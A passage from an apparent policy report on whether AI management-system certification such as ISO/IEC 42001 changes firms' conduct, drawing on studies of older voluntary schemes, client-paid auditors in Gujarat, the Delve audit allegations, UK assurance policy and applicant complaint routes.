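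The measure of conduct also has to be independent of the certificate. If Alder, the invented vendor with the biased software, set up a complaints address to pass its audit, it would receive more complaints even if its software had improved.

### What researchers know about certified AI firms

No published study of ISO/IEC 42001 or any other AI certification scheme meets these conditions. *LAAF* (2026), a paper on accountability in applications built on language models, reports that evidence on adoption "remains thin" because accredited certification began only in 2024 and 2025.

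A few studies report benefits. *CORTEX* (2025), a paper on scoring AI risks, cites two studies, one in logistics and one in clinical settings, that found gains in resilience, reputation and customer trust after firms implemented ISO/IEC 42001. Reputation and customer trust depend on how others see a firm, so they could rise even if its conduct stayed the same.

Firms' own accounts are more informative about procedure. *TVS Sidekick* (2025) describes how TVS SCS UK, a supply-chain company, prepared for the standard while introducing an AI assistant for its staff. The company first compared the requirements with the management systems it already ran. It drew much of its work on data management and cybersecurity from its existing system under ISO/IEC 27001, the information security standard. It also started a database of research on AI risks, open to all employees, and chose metrics for monitoring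 the assistant.

An account like this can show which procedures a firm added and which it merely relabelled, and it can help other firms estimate the work involved. It cannot show whether the assistant made fewer harmful mistakes as a result, or whether the firm would have chosen the same metrics anyway. Firms that found the exercise useless are less likely to write about it.

### Promises to the White House

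The largest study of whether AI companies keep their voluntary commitments examined promises made to the White House rather than certification. Fifteen AI companies agreed to eight commitments in 2023, and Apple joined them in 2024. The commitments included testing their models for dangerous abilities, protecting the files that contain the models, and reporting the models' limitations. They carried no penalties, and nobody was assigned to monitor them.

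In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own wording. They searched for what each company had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on 76% of them. The whole team settled the rest.

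The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, or 25 of the 30 indicators, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple came last with 13%. Eight companies had published nothing that met the commitment to reward outsiders for reporting flaws.

Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which a thief would need to copy the model. Eleven scored zero. The paper gives the average for this commitment as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another, but its description of the individual scores matches only 17%.

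A zero means the researchers found no adequate public evidence, so these scores measure disclosure. A company might protect its weights well but score zero because it keeps the details from potential thieves. With one exception, the commitments did not require companies to publish what they had done. High scores can also mislead. Companies scored 92% on average for marking AI-generated sound and images, partly because those that made no such products received full marks. Meta received a point for protecting children because of its partnerships with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms hinders the detection of abuse.

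Wang and colleagues had no comparison group and no scores from before the commitments, so they could not tell whether the commitments changed anything. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which they had commercial reasons to do anyway. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, scored 74% on average, compared with 41% for the other ten companies. The forum may have helped its members comply, but they include some of the richest AI developers, which can afford to employ large safety teams and publish a lot.

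Companies that already score well may also be more likely to seek certificates. Anthropic and Microsoft were among the best scorers at the end of 2024, before Anthropic announced its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and Microsoft announced one for Copilot. A researcher who first scored them in 2026 might have credited the certificates for practices the companies already had. However, OpenAI scored higher than either and does not list an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate.

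To fill the gap in the evidence, Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, explaining what they did and how it differed from what they would have done otherwise. Because companies would be describing their own conduct, the researchers also want outsiders to be able to verify the disclosures.

### Two schemes that attracted worse firms

Older schemes have existed long enough for better studies. One of the most instructive is Responsible Care, which the American chemical industry's trade association started in 1989, a few years after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990.

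All members of the association had to adopt the programme. Its six codes contained more than 100 management practices, but no limits on pollution. For example, a company had to have a programme for reducing waste, but it chose its own target and could in principle comply by using less office paper. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result, but no outsider had to check it. The association had never expelled a member for falling short.

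King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested the programme with data on 3,606 plants from 1987 to 1996. American plants above a certain size must report their toxic chemical releases to the government every year, whether or not they belong to any programme. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by how dangerous it was, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. For each plant, they then estimated the normal releases for its size and type that year, and subtracted the estimate from what the plant reported. A positive result meant the plant was dirtier than its peers.

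Companies that were dirtier than their peers were more likely to be members. So were larger and better-known companies, perhaps because they had more to lose from the industry's bad name. After joining, members did not clean up faster than other companies, and in some statistical models they improved more slowly. That difference disappeared when King and Lenox compared each company only with its own earlier record, but this comparison relies on the few companies that joined or left during the period. The data therefore show no sign that membership helped and only weak evidence that it did harm.

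The industry cut its toxic releases, weighted by the danger of each chemical, by nearly half over the ten years, so a study of members alone might have credited Responsible Care with a large improvement. But comparing members with non-members may miss some of the programme's benefit. Non-members sped up their reductions after 1990, and King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn critics' attention to them. Members may also have appeared to pollute more because they reported their releases more carefully.

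Web privacy seals produced a similar pattern of membership. In *Adverse Selection in Online 'Trust' Certifications and Search Results*, Edelman (2011) compared websites certified by TRUSTe, the best-known issuer, with other popular sites, using safety ratings from a separate service, SiteAdvisor. His earlier summary, *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness*, put the number of sites at more than 500,000. SiteAdvisor rated 5.4% of the certified sites as untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the others. The difference remained when he looked only at complex commercial sites. Edelman disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

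TRUSTe (2006) replied that 12% of applicants failed to earn its seal and that every certified site had to change something first. These figures can be consistent with SiteAdvisor's. Of every 1,000 applicants, TRUSTe would certify 880, of which about 48 would be untrustworthy by SiteAdvisor's standard. The share of all applicants that were untrustworthy would then be between about 5% and 17%, depending on how many of the 120 rejected sites were. Even at the low end, applicants were worse than other popular sites, and TRUSTe did not reject enough of them to offset the difference.

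TRUSTe's rules concerned privacy and informed choice about personal data, so a site could satisfy them and still be unsafe in other ways. Visitors who saw the seal might not have realized this. The figures describe sites at one point in time, so they cannot show whether the changes TRUSTe required improved the certified sites. Those sites could have improved even if there was adverse selection.

### Standards on paper and in practice

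Decoupling means adopting a standard on paper without changing daily practice. A vendor could write a procedure for testing its software, file the forms and let developers release new versions as before.

Responsible Care is the closest there is to a measured case. King and Lenox set out to test whether companies were adopting the programme in form without making the effort, and found that members did not improve faster than non-members. But they measured pollution, not what happened inside the plants. Some companies may have followed all the codes without reducing their pollution much. To distinguish these companies from those that made no effort, researchers would have to compare each company's written procedures with a sample of its actual decisions. An auditor used this method to discover that Birch, the other invented vendor, was releasing models without assessing them.

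The same uncertainty applies to a voluntary climate programme in which American electricity companies promised to reduce their emissions. Researchers found that members' carbon dioxide emissions fell no more than those of non-members.

### Schemes that went with better conduct

ISO 14001 is a management-system standard for environmental protection. Like Responsible Care, it sets no pollution limits, but companies must undergo an outside audit to be certified. Setting up the system and having it audited cost from $25,000 to more than $100,000 per plant.

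*Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (Potoski and Prakash, 2005) examined 3,709 American facilities covered by clean air laws, 151 of which held a certificate by the end of 2001. Regulators had formally found the facilities out of compliance for an average of 11.4% of 2000 and 2001. Facilities that regulators had inspected often were more likely to be certified, so simply comparing certified facilities with the rest could have been misleading. The study therefore estimated how likely each facility was to seek a certificate, using its size, location, previous violations and other details, and adjusted the comparison for that likelihood.

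They estimated that certification reduced the time out of compliance by 7.7 percentage points, or nearly two months over the two years, but the data are consistent with a reduction of anywhere from about 1 to 14 points.

The adjustment relies partly on the assumption that a plant's emissions affect its compliance record only by making it more or less likely to seek a certificate. Potoski and Prakash defend this assumption by arguing that clean air rules mostly prescribe equipment and paperwork and seldom limit how much a plant emits. But a plant with high emissions may attract more scrutiny and so more findings against it. The researchers report that their result did not depend on this assumption. Legal compliance is also a narrower outcome than cleaner air, but in their later book, *The Voluntary Environmentalists*, they concluded that certified plants also polluted less on average.

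The evidence on workplace safety supports the same conclusion. In *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?*, Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024) studied OHSAS 18001, the standard on which today's ISO 45001 is based. They combined confidential records from some of the world's largest certification bodies with injury data from a US government survey. About 300 of the workplaces were certified, according to BSI, which sells certification to the standard.

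Workplaces that sought a certificate already had fewer injuries than comparable ones, the opposite of what happened with Responsible Care. The researchers then compared how records changed at matched certified and uncertified workplaces. Certification reduced cases of injury and illness by an estimated 20%, and cases serious enough to restrict a person's work or move them to another job by an estimated 24%. For both reasons, buyers could treat the certificate as a sign of a safer workplace.

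BSI's claim that the research "conclusively" proved the point is too strong. Matching cannot rule out that certified workplaces were about to improve anyway, for instance under a new manager who also wanted the certificate. The injury data also come from employers' own records, and David Michaels, who led the US workplace safety agency, told Congress that the government survey captures only an estimated 40% to 70% of injuries. If certified employers went from recording 70% of their injuries to recording 56%, recorded injuries would fall by 20% even if actual injuries stayed the same. Certification could equally make employers record more of their injuries, and then the true improvement would be larger than the estimate.

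Results elsewhere are less consistent. Among about 5,000 Spanish firms, OHSAS 18001 certificates were only loosely related to accident rates and were more common in industries with worse accident records. McLeod evaluated COR, a Canadian safety certificate, and found that certified firms had 12% fewer lost-time injuries between 2001 and 2010, and 21% fewer between 2011 and 2015. The rate of disabling injuries, a broader category, rose in the first five years and fell after that. The benefits of a scheme can evidently take years to appear, or appear on one measure before another.

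ISO 9001, the quality standard, is the hardest of the five to interpret. Levine and Toffel (2010), in *Quality Management and Job Quality*, matched certified and uncertified employers among nearly 1,000 companies in California and found that the certified ones were far less likely to go out of business afterwards. But a certificate that wins contracts could keep a company in business without changing how it works, and a company that expects to close is unlikely to apply for one.

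### What separates the schemes

| Scheme | Outside check | Who tended to join | What happened afterwards | Source of the outcome data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care, 1990–1996 | None required | Companies dirtier than their peers | No faster improvement than non-members | Emissions reports required by law |
| TRUSTe seal | Review by TRUSTe, which rejected 12% of applicants | Less trustworthy websites | Not measured | A separate website rating service |
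| ISO 14001 | Audit | Plants that regulators inspected often | 7.7 percentage points less time out of compliance | Regulators' findings |
| OHSAS 18001 | Audit | Safer workplaces | 20% fewer injuries and illnesses | Government survey of employers |
| ISO 9001 | Audit | Not clear, because researchers matched the groups | Fewer companies closed | A matched sample of employers |

The schemes with better results all used outside audits, but an outside check is not enough, since TRUSTe had one too. In *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, Edelman blames TRUSTe's results on lax verification and contrasts TRUSTe with BBBOnline, a competing seal with somewhat stricter requirements.

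Penalties within the scheme seem to explain less. King and Lenox concluded from Responsible Care that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit sanctions. But Potoski and Prakash found an improvement under ISO 14001, even though they saw little in it besides the annual audits to punish members that broke its rules. The risk of failing an audit may be enough when a company has paid a lot for a certificate and its customers expect one.

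Certified chemical plants and factories also had regulators who could punish them whatever the certifier did. King and Lenox illustrate this point with the American nuclear industry, whose own association inspects power plants. Twice the association passed its findings to the government regulator, which in one case ordered a plant to shut down. The nuclear scheme also had fewer members and faced less commercial competition, so the regulator may not be the only reason it worked. In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, from the Tuck School of Business, King says more generally that effective programmes combine impartial checks with pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation.

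Leniency does not appear to work the same way. About half the states shielded companies from some of the legal consequences of violations they found in their own audits. Potoski and Prakash expected this to encourage certification, because companies would have less to fear from what auditors found. The laws made no clear difference to whether plants sought certificates, and plants in those states spent 6 percentage points more time out of compliance. States with worse compliance might have been more inclined to pass such laws, so the laws may not be the cause. Still, the finding does not support the idea that protecting firms from the results of audits makes them behave better.

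Five schemes are too few to establish which feature matters most, especially since they operated in different industries and researchers measured different outcomes. Potoski and Prakash acknowledge that they have no direct evidence for why ISO 14001 worked. They suggest that audits deter deliberate violations, while the management system catches those caused by ignorance, such as breaching a permit condition that nobody had read.

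Responsible Care changed after the research. By 2002 the industry had replaced its codes with a new management system and introduced a compulsory security programme with outside verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). King writes that a federal report credited the research with a direct role in improving Responsible Care. If so, outsiders could use public emissions data to question the industry's account of itself and force it to respond, which the programme's own rules had not allowed them to do.

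### How far the findings apply to AI

ISO/IEC 42001 is audited in much the same way as the better-performing schemes. Auditors follow the same general rulebook as for ISO 9001 and ISO 14001, visit the firm every year and can withdraw the certificate. Its content is closer to that of Responsible Care, since both prescribe management practices and let the company set its own targets. ISO 14001 and OHSAS 18001 also let the company set its own targets, so this feature does not by itself make a scheme ineffective.

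The improvements are most likely to carry over where a firm has overlooked something, as Birch did with its impact assessments. Many AI companies are young and have never had routines for such work, so they could benefit considerably. Alder, however, measured the bias and accepted it. Unlike an environmental auditor, who can cite the permit a plant has broken, Alder's auditor can cite only the limit Alder chose and whatever discrimination law applies.

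Firms also have less self-interest in reducing this kind of harm. When a worker is injured, the employer loses time, has to find replacement staff and may pay higher insurance premiums, so a safety system can pay for itself. Alder loses nothing when its software rejects a qualified woman. Certification would therefore probably do less for job applicants than the 20% reduction in injuries suggests.

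The greatest difference between AI certification and the older schemes is in the data available. Researchers could test the older schemes because the law already required companies to record emissions and injuries in a standard form, and regulators had already determined which plants were breaking the rules. These records have gaps, and companies supply much of the data themselves, but they do so whether or not they are certified. King and Lenox note that the chemical industry was among the most closely measured in the country and that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many other industries.

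For most uses of AI, there is no public data on how often each product fails. No public register shows how often each hiring tool wrongly rejects suitable people, or how often a customer-service agent gives harmful advice. Employers have published a few selection ratios under New York City's hiring law, but these cannot support a comparison of certified firms with others. Researchers could use news reports of AI failures instead, but journalists write more about famous companies, many of which hold certificates. Certified firms might then appear worse than others only because they receive more press coverage.

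If the estimate of 350 ISO/IEC 42001 certificates is roughly right, there are now enough for a first study, provided researchers can get the same measurements from similar uncertified firms. Potoski and Prakash studied 151 certified plants, and the safety study covered about 300 workplaces.

The EU may eventually supply some of the data needed to test whether certification changes what firms do. Once the AI Act's duties for hiring software apply in December 2027, providers will have to register their systems and report serious incidents, and authorities will start to find breaches. Researchers could then compare how often providers with and without ISO/IEC 42001 certification break the law, as Potoski and Prakash did for ISO 14001. To tell whether certification improved compliance or more compliant providers chose to certify, they would also need each provider's earlier record, which does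 not exist for most AI companies. Authorities or large customers could start collecting selection rates and incident reports from both certified and uncertified providers before the duties apply.

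## Can an auditor paid by the client be relied on?

Alder, the fictional vendor with the biased software, chooses and pays its own certification body, and can hire a different one when the contract ends. The employers who buy the software and the applicants it ranks therefore depend on the judgement of a body that earns money from Alder.

### What leniency is worth to an auditor

Suppose a certification body would earn 40,000 from Alder over a three-year cycle and would lose that income if it refused the certificate. If it wrongly certifies Alder and is found out, it loses 250,000 in other business. The expected loss from leniency is 12,500 if the chance of discovery is 5%, and 50,000 if the chance is 20%. The body therefore does better financially by being lenient in the first case and strict in the second.

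Auditors seldom face such a stark choice, because a client that falls short can usually fix its faults and try again. They are probably more tempted to do the client small favours, such as recording a major nonconformity as minor, sampling four records instead of forty, or accepting a weak excuse for leaving out a control.

Auditors also have reputations to protect, since buyers would stop trusting certificates from an auditor they knew to be careless. But a firm that only wants the certificate may prefer an auditor known to be lenient. Economists have found signs of this among credit rating agencies. Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies had more business at stake.

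Audits can be useful even when the client pays. Plants and workplaces certified to ISO 14001 and OHSAS 18001 paid their auditors, and certification was associated with better conduct. Finding out how much payment distorts auditors' reports requires someone to repeat their measurements.

### The Gujarat experiment

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) studied auditors paid by the companies they audit in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, plants there with a high potential for pollution have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. The plant hires and pays a private audit firm, which visits three times a year, takes pollution readings and reports to both the plant and the state regulator.

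The system had safeguards on paper. Auditors needed technical qualifications and had to renew their approval every two years. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and an audit firm could serve the same plant for no more than three years in a row. The regulator could strike off auditors who filed inaccurate reports.

Even so, plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit. A proper audit would have cost about 40,000 at a textile plant, the most common type in the study, so some auditors were probably not taking all the readings they reported.

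The researchers worked with the regulator and covered 473 plants. About half, chosen at random, moved to a new system with four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings.
- In the second year, auditors earned between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees per audit, depending on how closely their readings matched the repeat ones.

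Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at a sample of plants under the old system. This let the researchers compare auditors' reports with actual emissions in both groups.

| Share of readings | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Particulates just under the legal limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Particulates just under the legal limit, according to repeat readings | 19% | 14% |
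| All pollutants, falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (fine dust and soot), while the repeat readings showed that 59% did. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, although auditors still reported suspiciously many results just under the limit (between 75% and 100% of it).

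Audit firms that worked under both systems at once were 18 percentage points less likely to report compliance at plants under the new one. The improvement therefore did not depend on attracting more honest auditors.

Plants under the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audit visits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of plants under the old system. The reduction was mostly in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants, so the share of readings within the limits barely changed. A few very dirty plants under the old system account for part of the difference. Limiting the influence of the most extreme readings reduces the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14, although Duflo and colleagues give reasons to think those readings were genuine.

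The researchers tested the changes as a package, so they cannot say how much each one contributed. They have some evidence that paying for accuracy helped, because reported pollution at plants under the new system jumped when these payments began.

The main lesson for AI certification is that qualified auditors, working under sensible rules, still filed false reports when the plants chose and paid them. But the experiment had advantages that a voluntary AI scheme lacks. Anyone with the right equipment can repeat a particulate reading, whereas two honest auditors may disagree about whether Alder's risk criteria are adequate. The regulator could also cut off a plant's electricity, so a truthful report had consequences. Finally, the law required the plants to have an audit, while Alder could respond to a strict auditor by leaving the scheme.

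### The Delve affair

In March 2026 an anonymous author accused an American startup, Delve, of organising sham audits. Delve sells software that helps companies prepare for ISO/IEC 27001 certificates and for SOC 2 reports, in which licensed accountants assess how a company protects its customers' data. It had backing from the startup accelerator Y Combinator and had reached a valuation of $300 million.

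In *Delve*, DeepDelver (2026) claims to work for one of the company's clients and to have pooled information with others. The article draws on a leaked spreadsheet of audit reports. According to Corporate Compliance Insights, DeepDelver found that 493 of 494 SOC 2 reports were nearly identical, down to the grammatical errors, with only the client's name and logo changed. Draft reports allegedly contained the auditor's tests and conclusions before the client had submitted any evidence.

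DeepDelver also alleges that Delve supplied minutes of board meetings that never took place and gave every customer the same list of ten risks. The author says their company had a web page listing its security measures before it had done any work. Delve first asked for $15,000, the author writes, but lowered the price to $6,000 and added ISO/IEC 27001 and a security test. The author admits that the company knowingly adopted inaccurate policies because it did not have time to rewrite them, so if this account is true, the client helped to mislead its own customers.

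Delve's founders deny the accusations, calling them a "coordinated smear campaign" based on fabricated claims, selected screenshots and data taken out of context, according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud*. Inc. reports that Delve attributes the similarities between reports to standard templates. Infinity Compliance quotes the company as saying, "We have never signed an audit report," and reports its explanation that independent auditors review the evidence and issue the final reports.

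Templates could explain identical headings, descriptions of common controls and even repeated grammatical errors. A draft might also contain a standard conclusion that the auditor is supposed to change after testing. But if auditors had found a fault at even one company in fifty, about ten of the 494 reports should have described one. An investigator would need the auditors' working papers to establish whether they carried out the tests.

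The aftermath is better established than the accusations. Y Combinator removed Delve from its directory, and Kocalar confirmed that the two companies had "parted ways". A leaked message quoted in Captain Compliance's *The Delve Scandal* (2026) suggests that Y Combinator asked Delve to leave, but Captain Compliance is a vendor in the same industry and describes the message only as reported. Several clients announced that they were moving to competitors. These departures don't prove the accusations, because partners and clients might also have left an innocent company that was getting bad publicity.

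No prosecutor, regulator or licensing board is publicly known to have acted against Delve, and Fortune (2026) still described the matter as allegations in May. Delve is a defendant in at least one private lawsuit, which concerns a data breach at Mercor, a company that hires people to train AI systems, according to a Business Insider report carried by ShowBiz & Sports Lifestyle. The report says Delve had "certified" another defendant's compliance, but Delve says it does not issue audit reports, so the journalist apparently confused the software vendor with the auditor.

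The AICPA, the professional body for American accountants, has tightened its checks on SOC 2 work without naming Delve. Accounting firms already undergo peer review, in which other accountants inspect their work. In May 2026 the AICPA told reviewers that looking at one SOC 2 file was often not enough, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*. Reviewers who see warning signs, such as unreasonably short timelines, may need to compare about five files and look for identical risk assessments, sample sizes and tests.

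The problem was known before the accusations. In February, the Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility* quoted an auditor at Schellman who said that some firms' reports were identical except for the client's logo. Schellman competes with those firms, so has an interest in criticising them, but the AICPA evidently took the concern seriously.

The software vendors add a second conflict of interest. According to the Journal of Accountancy's *SOC engagements*, a vendor may refer many clients to one auditor, set the deadline, or sell the audit in a package and fix its price. An auditor that offends a vendor sending it hundreds of clients could lose most of its business, rather than the one fee it would lose by offending a single client.

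### Why this matters for AI certificates

The accusations do not concern ISO/IEC 42001, but AI certificates come from much the same market. Schellman, for example, does SOC 2 work and also certifies companies to both ISO standards, which share a rulebook for audits. Customers' purchasing rules drive demand for both SOC 2 reports and AI certificates, and a supplier that only needs to satisfy such a rule has little reason to pay for a demanding audit.

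Templates may be even more tempting in AI certification, because much of the evidence consists of policies, risk assessments and impact assessments, which software can produce for hundreds of firms at once. An auditor who read only the documents would have passed Birch, the invented vendor that skipped its impact assessments. Cheap template audits also undermine the economic case for certification, because buyers can't use a certificate to identify careful vendors if careless ones can get it cheaply.

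### Can mathematics replace the auditor?

*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* compares several proposed ways to verify claims about AI without relying on an auditor's word. With a zero-knowledge proof, a company can show that a computation was done correctly without revealing confidential details such as the model's inner workings. Anyone can check the proof, but producing it takes a lot of computation.

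| Method | What users still have to accept |
|---|---|
| Zero-knowledge proof | High computing costs |
| Secure hardware that isolates the computation | The hardware's maker and design are trustworthy |
| Several providers repeat the computation | At least one provider is honest |
| Statistical checks, such as fingerprints of a model's internal activity | The result is probable, not certain |

*Don't Trust the Process* (Paris, Moon and Guo, 2026) argues that cryptographic and statistical verification can itself mislead people. Its criticism is not aimed at audits by people. Researchers have to simplify a governance problem to turn it into a computation, and the paper argues that the assumptions they share contain systematic fallacies. Dishonest developers can exploit the resulting loopholes and still pass verification, which makes them look trustworthy. Paris and colleagues do not reject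 verification, but want researchers from more disciplines to combine technical checks with other kinds.

Their argument can be tested on *OVIG* (2026), a proposed method for checking that a provider trained an AI model as promised. The provider first posts a tamper-proof record of the training, and a committee then checks randomly chosen intervals of it. If the provider cheated in 10 of 100 intervals and the committee checks 20, the committee has only about a 9.5% chance of missing all ten. This assumes the provider could not predict which intervals the committee would choose, so in *OVIG* the committee chooses them after training.

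A second assumption, that most committee members are honest, is harder to guarantee. *OVIG* states this assumption openly and leaves attacks that corrupt a majority outside its scope. If the provider chose and paid the members, it would have the same influence over them as Alder has over its auditor, and the committee could approve a dishonest provider even though the mathematics was correct. This weakness arises only if somebody uses the method without making the committee independent. In this case, Paris and colleagues are right that a technical method can depend on solving an institutional problem that it doesn't solve itself.

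A proof also establishes only the claim it covers. Alder could prove that it scored every applicant with the same model, and that model would still advance women at 0.7 times the rate of men. An employer who saw the word "verified" might assume someone had checked for bias.

### Which remedies would help?

Accreditation and licensing mainly address competence. They also give somebody the power to remove a bad auditor, but only after the problem is discovered. Gujarat's auditors needed official approval and still filed false reports. Licensed accountants sign SOC 2 reports, yet the AICPA still found it had to strengthen its reviews. ISO/IEC 42006 requires certification bodies to show that they understand AI, but it doesn't change who pays them. Accreditation bodies could learn from the AICPA and compare a certification body's reports in batches instead of reading each one separately.

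Random assignment and pooled fees deal with the conflict of interest directly, because the client can no longer reward a lenient auditor with more work. The fee has to cover the cost of a proper audit, or auditors will still skip necessary work. In a voluntary market, firms could avoid such a scheme by choosing one that lets them pick their auditor. A large customer such as Microsoft could prevent this by accepting certificates only from schemes that assign auditors, though a smaller buyer would have little chance of imposing such a rule.

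Repeat checks make a lenient audit more likely to be discovered. In the example at the start of this section, raising the chance of discovery from 5% to 20% made leniency unprofitable. If a second auditor re-examined one client in five at half the cost of a full audit, the average bill would rise by 10%. For Alder, the second auditor could recalculate the ratio of 0.7 from the software's logs. For Birch, it could draw a new sample from the release log.

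These measures support one another. Duflo and colleagues point out that if auditors are paid more but their work isn't checked, the plant can still pay them secretly. If their work is checked but they aren't randomly assigned, they still have a reason to seek a reputation for leniency. Accreditation bodies could probably introduce repeat checks most easily, since these don't require a new payment system, but the Gujarat experiment cannot show how well the checks would work alone.

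Publishing audit reports would let outsiders look for copied text. A customer who receives one SOC 2 report cannot tell that hundreds of others contain the same findings. DeepDelver could compare them only because of a leak. Firms have good reasons to keep some details secret, particularly about security, but certification bodies could publish redacted reports or send full copies to an accreditation body for comparison. Certification bodies could also publish how many applicants they turn away. If a body has never refused anyone, its applicants may all have been excellent, but buyers would have reason to question how strict it is.

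### What the UK chose

Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology considered some of these remedies in its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025). AI assurance means measuring and communicating how trustworthy AI systems are, including through audits and certification. The roadmap counted more than 524 companies in the British AI assurance market and warned that the quality of their work was unclear.

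It compared three ways to improve quality:

- professional certification or registration of individual assessors
- certification of the methods that assessors use, such as tests for bias
- accreditation of the companies that provide assurance

The government favoured the first in the near term. It judged that the market was not ready for the other two, partly because good practice was still developing. A certificate for a particular method might suggest that experts agreed on it when they did not. Even for individuals, the government thought it might be too early to set up a regulated professional body.

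The roadmap promised a consortium to support the new profession and a framework of the skills required. It also announced an £11 million fund for new assurance tools, due to open for applications in spring 2026. BCS, the professional body for IT, said the consortium would develop the basics of the profession in its first year, including a code of ethics. BCS had called for assessors to be registered, which could bring a professional body like BCS more members.

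Too few auditors understand AI. Better training would help with that, but it would do less about the conflict of interest. In Gujarat, the same audit firms, with the same qualifications, reported more honestly when somebody other than the client chose and paid them. The roadmap also recognised that firms often hinder independent work by withholding information from assessors, and it proposed to study what access assessors need. But none of its three options would stop the client from choosing and paying the auditor.

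The government that published the roadmap has since left office. UKAS, the British accreditation body, has been developing accreditation for organisations that certify firms to ISO/IEC 42001. There is little public evidence of what the consortium or the fund has achieved.

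## When a certified system does harm, who has to answer for it?

Suppose Hazel applies for a job and the employer's software ranks her too low for an interview. The software comes from Alder, the invented vendor with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, and it advances women at 0.7 times the rate of men. Hazel suspects bias but can't prove it.

### Where the applicant can complain

Hazel can write to Alder, which set up a complaints address when it decided to accept the ratio. The certification body checks how Alder handles complaints in every surveillance audit, so Alder has a reason to record her complaint and reply, but the standard does not require Alder to rank her again.

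Hazel can also write to the certification body. Standards Malaysia's *MS ISO/IEC 17021-1:2015* (2017) reproduces the general rules for these bodies. Under the rules on complaints, the body must gather and verify the information it needs, so she does not have to prove her case first. Whenever possible, the body must acknowledge the complaint, report on progress and tell her the result. If her complaint is valid, the body must also refer it to Alder. NQA (2024), a certification body, accepts written complaints about its clients from all interested parties.

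What happens to Hazel's complaint could depend on how she words it. If she writes that the software rejected her unfairly, she is asking the auditors to judge a ranking, which they never certified. If she writes that Alder ignored her report of bias, or left women with career breaks out of its impact assessment, her complaint concerns the management system they certified. But she has not seen the impact assessment and has no right to see it.

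Hazel would find it easier to complain about advertising, because all the evidence she needs is on Alder's website. If the site describes the software as "certified fair", Alder is breaking its contract with the certification body, because clients may not imply that the body has certified a product. The body must then act, for example by demanding a correction, suspending the certificate, publicising the misuse or going to court.

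Hazel probably won't see the confidential audit report. Under the rulebook's opening principles, interested parties should have some access to non-confidential information about the conclusions of particular audits, such as those that follow a complaint. She may therefore learn that the certification body upheld her complaint, but not what it found.

If the certification body ignores Hazel, she can complain to the accreditation body that approved it. The accreditation body can ask whether the certification body followed the complaint rules, and can ultimately end that body's accreditation. It does not decide whether Alder keeps its certificate and cannot get Hazel an interview.

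### When a firm loses its certificate

A firm can lose its certificate if its management system fails persistently or seriously, but harm to an outsider is not in itself a ground for withdrawing it. If Alder followed its procedures, measured the ratio and had the right manager accept it, Hazel's rejection could be the result of the management system working as planned.

Certification bodies can describe the threshold for suspension differently. DNV's *Procedure for suspension and withdrawal of certificate* refers to a system that has "persistently and seriously" failed, whereas the rulebook's wording is "persistently or seriously". Read literally, DNV's wording would not cover a firm with a single serious failure. BSI suspends clients only in exceptional circumstances. Under the rulebook, most suspensions last no more than six months.

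There appears to be no widely reported case of a certification body suspending or withdrawing an AI certificate after an incident, but such cases could be hard to find. BSI's public directory shows whether a certificate is current, is suspended or was withdrawn within the last month, so older withdrawals presumably disappear from it. Another BSI document, which still contains an editor's comment, suggests that the directory lists only active certificates. Someone who looks up a firm a year after an incident might find no entry and be unable to tell whether the firm lost its certificate, let it expire or never had one.

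### A certified firm in court

The software company Workday has been certified, and it has also been sued over its hiring software. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, brought the case in 2023, alleging that employers using Workday's platform had rejected him for more than 100 jobs, often within minutes.

In June 2025 Workday (2025) announced an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate from Schellman and a statement from another assessor, Coalfire, that its AI governance was in line with the NIST framework. According to the announcement, this step "directly addresses any concerns" about how Workday handles AI risks to human rights and safety. Less than four weeks earlier, a judge had provisionally allowed older applicants to join together in an age discrimination claim against the company.

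The case continued despite the certificate. In June 2026 Judge Rita Lin let claims under California law and federal disability law proceed, according to *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026). One claim is that the software treats gaps in a person's employment history as a sign of disability. Workday denies wrongdoing and says it tests its products rigorously. Corporate Compliance Insights stresses that the ruling concerned whether the applicants had stated valid claims, and that the court has not found any discrimination.

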